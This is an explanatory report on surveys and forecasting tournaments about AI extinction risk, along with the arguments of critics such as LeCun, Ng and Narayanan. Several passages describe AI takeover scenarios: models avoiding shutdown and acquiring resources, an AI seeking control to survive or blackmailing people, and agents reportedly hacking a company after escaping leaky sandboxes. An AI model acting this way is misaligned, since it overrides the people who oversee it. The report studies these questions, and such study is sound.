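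AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 but had apparently not published the results by early December 2026, so the newest ESPAI figures are three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a comment under the forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results should be out soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the forecasting literature, still relied on the 2023 edition.

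### Where AI authors agreed and where they split

On what to do about AI, respondents agreed most widely about safety research. Seventy per cent thought society should give it more priority, and only 8% wanted less. Support for giving it more priority had grown since 2016, with most of the increase occurring by 2022. But Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly enough that a person could dismiss extinction entirely and still want more of it. Their examples included making machine learning easier to interpret and policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. Half of the respondents were also given work on bias as an example.

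Respondents also widely agreed that some harms far less severe than extinction deserve concern. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 73% did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

Respondents agreed less about the problem that most worries safety specialists. They read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable.

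They split almost evenly on speed. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share of 675 respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower. Only one in twenty chose "much slower", the option closest to the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for seven months earlier. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of being overtaken by less careful competitors should not have deterred them from choosing a slower pace. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes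 a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Did the questions lead the respondents?

When the preprint came out in January 2024, news outlets reported in their headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers who thought the survey was biased towards alarm.

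Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

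His point about the assumption applies to the overall-impact question, but the three extinction questions did not include that assumption. Their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption cannot have produced the 5%. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because asking someone for the probability of extinction suggests that the possibility is worth estimating. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, she adds that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

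Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Critics had made the same objection to the Center for AI Safety's statement, and it is true of both. A respondent who says 5% may be thinking of engineered viruses, an AI that escapes control, or no specific scenario.

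Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues largely agree, noting that AI authors are not trained forecasters and that seemingly small changes in wording change their answers a lot. In 2023, for example, forecasts of when machines could do "every task" and "every occupation" were still 69 years apart. Grace makes a narrower defense of the survey, that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

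Some critics also objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular donor, and that her team spent much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymised answers, so readers can check the survey for themselves.

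### The people who did not answer

Another criticism was that hardly anyone had answered the extinction questions. In 2022, out of 738 respondents, 149 answered the general version and 162 answered the loss-of-control version. These numbers were low because the questions went to only a random part of the sample, not because most people skipped them. In 2023 the three versions together had 2,637 answers, from 95% of respondents. A random sample of 149 is still small, and a percentage based on it could easily be off by eight points. About nine times as many people got the general question in 2023, and the median answer was the same.

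Few people dropped out of the survey. AI Impacts calculated that the medians would still be 5% even if the missing answers had all come from the least worried people.

The 85% who never replied are a more serious problem. Response rates this low are common in large surveys of specialists, and a later survey led from University College London had a rate of only 4%, but the people who reply may still not be typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which people about to attend an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the general question and gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. The altered wording and two more years of AI progress may account for some of the gap with ESPAI's 5%, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are probably much more worried than most.

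Grace and colleagues have good evidence that worried people did not create the survey's 5% median on the extinction questions, even if they were overrepresented. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they are worried about it.

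The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, but industry and academic respondents both had a median of 5%. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia had a median of 10%, so more replies from that region might have raised the overall figures.

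Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she does not usually respond to strangers' emails asking for more work. She suspected that other busy senior people would do the same. To some extent they did, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 59% of these highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. Mitchell also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, so its results do not show what researchers who publish only at those conferences think.

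None of these checks would detect people who decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Twelve answers are too few to establish AI Impacts' view that the resulting bias is small.

A modest non-response bias could move the median slightly. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone on the list would be just below 5%. For the median to fall to a small fraction of 1%, non-respondents would have to differ from respondents far more than any of the groups that Grace and colleagues compared differed from each other.

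### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". The evidence for this comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting study of specialists and superforecasters. They asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some of the graduates first saw examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other graduates', where a 5% estimate lowered by a full six orders would be 1 in 20 million.

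AI Impacts doubts that anything like this happened with AI authors. A respondent who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that all of these stood for tiny numbers. Those who had thought most about AI risk gave somewhat higher estimates than the others. They are likely to have already met comparisons with other rare events, so if such comparisons made people lower their estimates, theirs should have been the lowest.

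The argument about whole numbers is the most convincing of these. The last one is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about AI risk precisely because it worries them. Grace and colleagues also accept that a similar effect might occur among AI authors, though they expect training in mathematics to give those authors some protection. In the experiment, the graduates who saw the examples also answered in an unusual format, and either change could have lowered their estimates. The lower answers are also not clearly better, since someone who has just read about lightning may anchor on a tiny number as easily as someone facing a percentage box anchors on a larger one.

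### Extinction or disempowerment?

Grace fully concedes one criticism, that the survey can't show how much of a respondent's 5% is for extinction itself. AI Impacts added disempowerment to the extinction questions so that they would cover any future that would effectively be the end of humanity. Grace suspects that extinction may be a small part of the 5%. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often say they are more worried about things other than extinction.

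She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can be misleading, since extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind. A person who could not imagine an AI killing every human might easily imagine one that left people with no say in how the world is run. Writers still shorten it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, gives the 14.4% mean from the hundred-year version as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk" and leaves out disempowerment. The median for extinction alone on that version can be at most 5%, but we can't tell from the survey how far below 5% it is.

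## Forecasters and specialists who debated without converging, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) how likely AI was to cause extinction, not counting disempowerment. Participants had months to think, while the published AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 spent about 16 minutes on their survey. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. They mostly couldn't, so in 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group to work out why.

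### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 counted as AI specialists.

Hadshar, who wrote an analysis of the AI results with the institute, describes a tournament in four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, explained them in writing and refined both in teams. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. The institute gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had a reason to be persuasive as well as accurate.

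Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. This method encourages accuracy only if the other participants are also trying to be accurate, and it is not yet clear whether people who score well make better long-range forecasts.

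The table gives median forecasts for catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and extinction. The institute counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists (30, or 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
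| Best-scoring fifth of AI specialists (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The specialists' median estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The specialists also differed widely among themselves. At least three of the 29 must have put the probability of extinction at 0.24% or less, while at least half put it at 3% or more.

In both groups, participants who better predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. That might be a reason to trust the lower estimates, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, so the superforecasters' low estimates are unlikely to be due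 to ignorance of the experts' views.

Participants wrote millions of words over those months, but neither group persuaded the other much. They agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

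### Eight weeks of structured argument

When the XPT results came out in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, with a dozen other questions to answer, was too short to absorb them. The institute had already run a second study that bears on his objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, starting shortly after the pause letter and ending the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

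The team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to give at least 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The team chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and specialists are in general.

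The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics questioned outside experts on AI risk in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

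Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covers both extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the "permanent and severe disempowerment" in AI Impacts' survey, because it excludes a large and prosperous population living under the rule of machines.

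| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower risk estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

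Even the small changes in the table had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public seemed to be taking the danger more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which the participant called "a public statement by most of the leading figures". Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after learning how much risk Geoffrey Hinton and other developers saw. The warnings of May 2023 thus helped lower at least one concerned participant's forecast and raise at least one sceptic's. A public warning gives people reason to think the danger is larger than they believed, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will act to reduce it.

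### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The team chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The team then worked out what they should believe if the answer was no, using the formula

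P = q·P(if yes) + (1 − q)·P(if no)

Here P is a person's present forecast and q is the probability of a yes. The formula holds because a consistent forecaster's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they may hold later, weighted by likelihood. One sceptic came across this rule by accident on a call, after estimating a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then thought "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and multiplied it by ten.

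The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, for 121 pairs, and ranked the pairs by how much the answer would narrow their disagreement. The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Yael and Blake.

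Yael, from the concerned group, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael gave a 31.5% chance that the answer would be yes, which would raise the forecast to 30.5%. For the forecasts after a yes and a no to average 22.9%, weighted by their probabilities, Yael's forecast after a no must be (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) ÷ 0.685, or 19.4%. Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, gave a 15% chance of a yes and would hardly change that forecast either way.

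| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 points |
| If yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

To calculate the expected gap, the team took a kind of average of Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% probabilities of a yes, which gave 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report a drop of 1.2 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the gap shrinks by about 5%. They chose that scale because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

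A one-point reduction is small for the best crux the study found, but the formula makes a large reduction hard to get. If we use Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's present forecast already accounts for both answers. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected reduction comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a yes is. A crux would close most of the gap only if they disagreed strongly about whether something would happen but agreed about what it would mean. Blake and Yael disagree about what it would mean, and a yes would leave them further apart than they are now.

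The formula also limits how much the sceptics could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The median sceptic would move to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that it would. Most of the convergence the team expected would come from METR not finding them, which would make the concerned group slightly less worried.

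The team also scored how much each answer would change an individual's forecast, regardless of whether it narrowed the gap between the groups. Some popular topics scored poorly. Neither faster economic growth in the United States by 2030 nor a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release would have changed the median forecast in either group. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not change theirs. The sceptics would pay more attention if superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants saw such a change mainly as a sign of new evidence. If so, the two groups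 needed to hear from different experts, and one list of eminent signatories could not have convinced both.

### Where the two sides agreed

The groups were much closer on longer timescales. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

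| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a bad outcome a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 30%. They disagreed about the timing. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, while the median sceptic gave 2450.

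In the XPT forecasts, the gap between specialists and superforecasters also narrowed over longer periods. The specialists' median for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The assumption reduced the ratio for 2100 from about nine to six but did not remove the gap, so the groups disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive. They also disagreed about how dangerous it would be, or at least about how quickly the danger would follow.

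The two groups agreed less about the next thousand years than it appears, because they were thinking of different disasters. The concerned group's median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. But the sceptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that people would misuse AI in a way that ruins human well-being.

The agreement still matters for policy. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics because they considered themselves worried. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

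### Why they differed

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups failed to converge. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written themselves. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

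The omission is important because the sceptics' main argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of going wrong. The risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 97% if all five must go right for humanity to survive. People can therefore agree on how likely each step is and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

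The groups chose different default assumptions partly because they compared AI with different things in the past. The sceptics started from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as when humans wiped out the large mammals on most continents. Neither comparison is obviously right, and each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

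The two groups also disagreed about speed. The sceptics expected long delays between an invention and its widespread use, slow progress in robotics, and some important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. This helps explain why they expected very capable AI by 2100 but did not expect it to displace humans for another 350 years. The concerned group thought that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI could act in the physical world by bribing or blackmailing people. The sceptics also saw no particular reason for an AI to want everyone dead. The concerned group answered that it might kill people as a side effect of taking the resources it needed for some other goal.

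Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Another reader of the summary offered a simpler explanation, that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so the sceptics could point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history needs a theory. A third reader agreed, but thought this did not help the concerned side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to move people with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason not to place great confidence in the argument, but it is weaker evidence about superforecasters in general. The team had chosen sceptics who still put the risk below 1% after months of debate in the XPT, and who were therefore among the people least likely to be persuaded. The concerned group came largely through a foundation and a movement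 that already took the danger seriously.

### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the XPT's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave in 2022 to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

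| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median specialist expected the gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. The specialists were too cautious, but their AI forecasts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters'.

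Across the full set of questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, but there they were more accurate. The typical participant in either group did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

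The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. Superforecasters therefore cannot use these results to dismiss the specialists' fears, but the specialists' better record on AI does not show that those fears are justified either. The test is limited because it measures accuracy across all the subjects together, and few of the 38 questions were about AI. Someone could also predict benchmark scores very well without being able to judge whether an AI would turn against its makers.

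A later survey shows that people worried about AI can forecast its progress well, at least over a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, helped to analyse 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark and the revenue of AI companies, which was nearly double their forecast. Respondents who expected AI able to do every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results did not settle which timeline was right.

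More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

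## The main dissenters and their arguments, 2023 to 2026

The best-known critics of the 2023 statements make different arguments. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng think extinction from AI is extremely unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to manage it, and doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on extinction. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender object to the attention the subject gets, and Melanie Mitchell questions how much AI systems understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, think the statements were far too mild. Critics who put the risk near zero directly contradict the signers, but several of the other arguments could be sound even if the risk were large.

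### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, four researchers met in Toronto to debate the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause, spoke for it. LeCun, then at Meta, and Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against.

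Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI poses an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing to the opponents, which made them the winners. That figure is uncertain because the voting system apparently failed at the end and people voted later by email. One account puts final support at 61%, a swing of six points. If some of the audience didn't reply, the two votes came from different groups, and a three-point swing could easily be chance. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinion, but a net swing doesn't measure that, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On either count, more than three-fifths of the voters still supported the motion after hearing two prominent experts argue against it.

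The two opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, gave conflicting reasons. In interviews that the moderator recorded for The Hub before the debate (Griffiths, 2023), LeCun said he expected people to build machines smarter than themselves and keep them under control, while Mitchell did not expect AI to become that capable or independent in the near future. LeCun was in some ways closer to Bengio than to Mitchell. He saw no existential threat because he expected engineers to make AI safe, whereas Bengio wanted people to accept that there was a threat so that engineers would do that work.

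### LeCun: an engineering problem

LeCun compares AI safety to jet engine safety. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, and he thought the same was true of human-level AI in 2023. He expects superhuman AI to arrive gradually rather than overnight. In his view, engineers will first build systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), switch them off if necessary and improve them step by step.

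He also sees no reason for such machines to want power. He told Griffiths that humans want to dominate each other because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no such desire, and that even among humans the smartest are not usually the ones who seek to lead. He argues that if criminals use AI, the far larger number of people who oppose them will have better AI. If AI cannot be made safe, he says, people will abandon it, as they did the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers considered in the 1950s.

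Bengio replies that an AI could seek control without a human appetite for power. Surviving would help it achieve almost any goal, and controlling its surroundings, including the people in them, would make it more likely to survive. Hinton often adds that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Tegmark questioned whether companies would be as careful as LeCun assumed. Safety researchers had advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, but companies competing for customers had already done both.

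In 2023, LeCun conceded that the language models of the time were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried because he expected them to fall short of that level and be replaced by a safer design, which he had in mind but had not built.

LeCun, who has left Meta to found a company called AMI Labs, has not become more worried since. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned. When she asked him about OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, he answered that the agents had done what people asked of them and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

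That explanation fits his view that such failures are engineering faults which people can fix. But in 2023 he was relying on the sandbox as one of the safeguards, and three years later a leading AI company had built a bad one. Much of his dispute with Bengio is therefore about whether the companies will be competent and careful enough, which nobody can settle by analysing the technology alone.

### Ng: one in ten million

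Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, gave the same US Senate forum as Bengio a far lower estimate. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, dated December 2023, he wrote that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen". He could no more disprove them than he could prove that our radio signals will not lead aliens to come and kill us. He therefore proposed breaking a disaster down into steps and estimating each one. For an AI takeover within the next hundred years, he gave:

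1. a chance below 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity;
2. a chance below 1 in 100 that the other leading systems fail to notice and stop it;
3. a chance below 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 10 million chance per century that AI wipes out humanity, or about once in a billion years. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 lives a century, so a government that believed Ng would have little reason to give extinction much attention.

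The method lets a critic see which number to dispute. The second estimate is the most doubtful. Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a fault that turns one system against people may well be present in the others, which then could not be relied on to stop it. Someone who gave each step a 10% chance would arrive at 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure. The billion-year figure also assumes that the risk stays constant for as long as AI exists, although AI is changing quickly.

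The three steps also describe only one route to disaster. Tegmark described another to Griffiths, in which companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control or needed, even though no system has gone rogue. Ng called his calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but he still believed the risk of a takeover was "vanishingly small".

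Andrew Ng said much the same in September 2026, when he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" after an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off new alarm (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also compares them to science fiction. He told Cerf that superintelligence was a reasonable subject for speculation but harmful as the dominant topic (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He attributed the alarm to naive 25-year-olds at AI companies, many of whom, he said, are not really engineers. That may be true of some employees, but it does not explain why Hinton and Bengio are also alarmed.

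In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues more specifically that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that enlarging language models won't produce one. He thinks the companies get round this by claiming that their models will work out how to build one, an idea that dates from the 1960s. If he is right, extinction in the next few years is very unlikely. But his objection is mostly about how near the technology is, which is the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky distrusted in 2017. To show how fast AI had advanced, Bengio reminded the Senate forum that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

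### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will change the world but expect it to do so slowly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, not something like "a separate species". The term does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

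Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. After researchers discover a new method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. They expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system could then do impressive things in a laboratory without having much power in the world, and society would have time to notice problems and make rules. They would rather make institutions resilient to many kinds of failure than try to restrict access to powerful AI.

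The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) offer a strong reply in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They grant that automation has modest effects when AI only takes over tasks one at a time, but argue that this no longer holds once AI also does research, because better AI then helps to produce still better AI. They also expect competition to remove the human supervisors on whom Narayanan and Kapoor rely, because firms that wait for people to approve each decision will lose to firms that don't.

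Narayanan has since made his position more conditional. In July 2026 he gave a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026). He said that he and Kapoor were "not AI skeptics", and that their framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not "particularly losing sleep over it".

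Narayanan's reason, given in a later post, is what happened to programmers. He recalls that people expected software output to explode, and engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They ship software somewhat faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects the same in AI research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task while people do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thinks relying on people for this work slows progress but also helps keep them in control.

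A research process with no people in it could end that control, so Narayanan proposes regulating such closed loops, which he considers a better target than the amount of computing power a company uses. He and his opponents are now wary of much the same event, but they still disagree about how close it is and whether companies will leave people in the process when removing them would be faster. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI scepticism in general. He points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast, so a sceptic can accept the direction and doubt the speed.

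### Can anyone estimate the probability?

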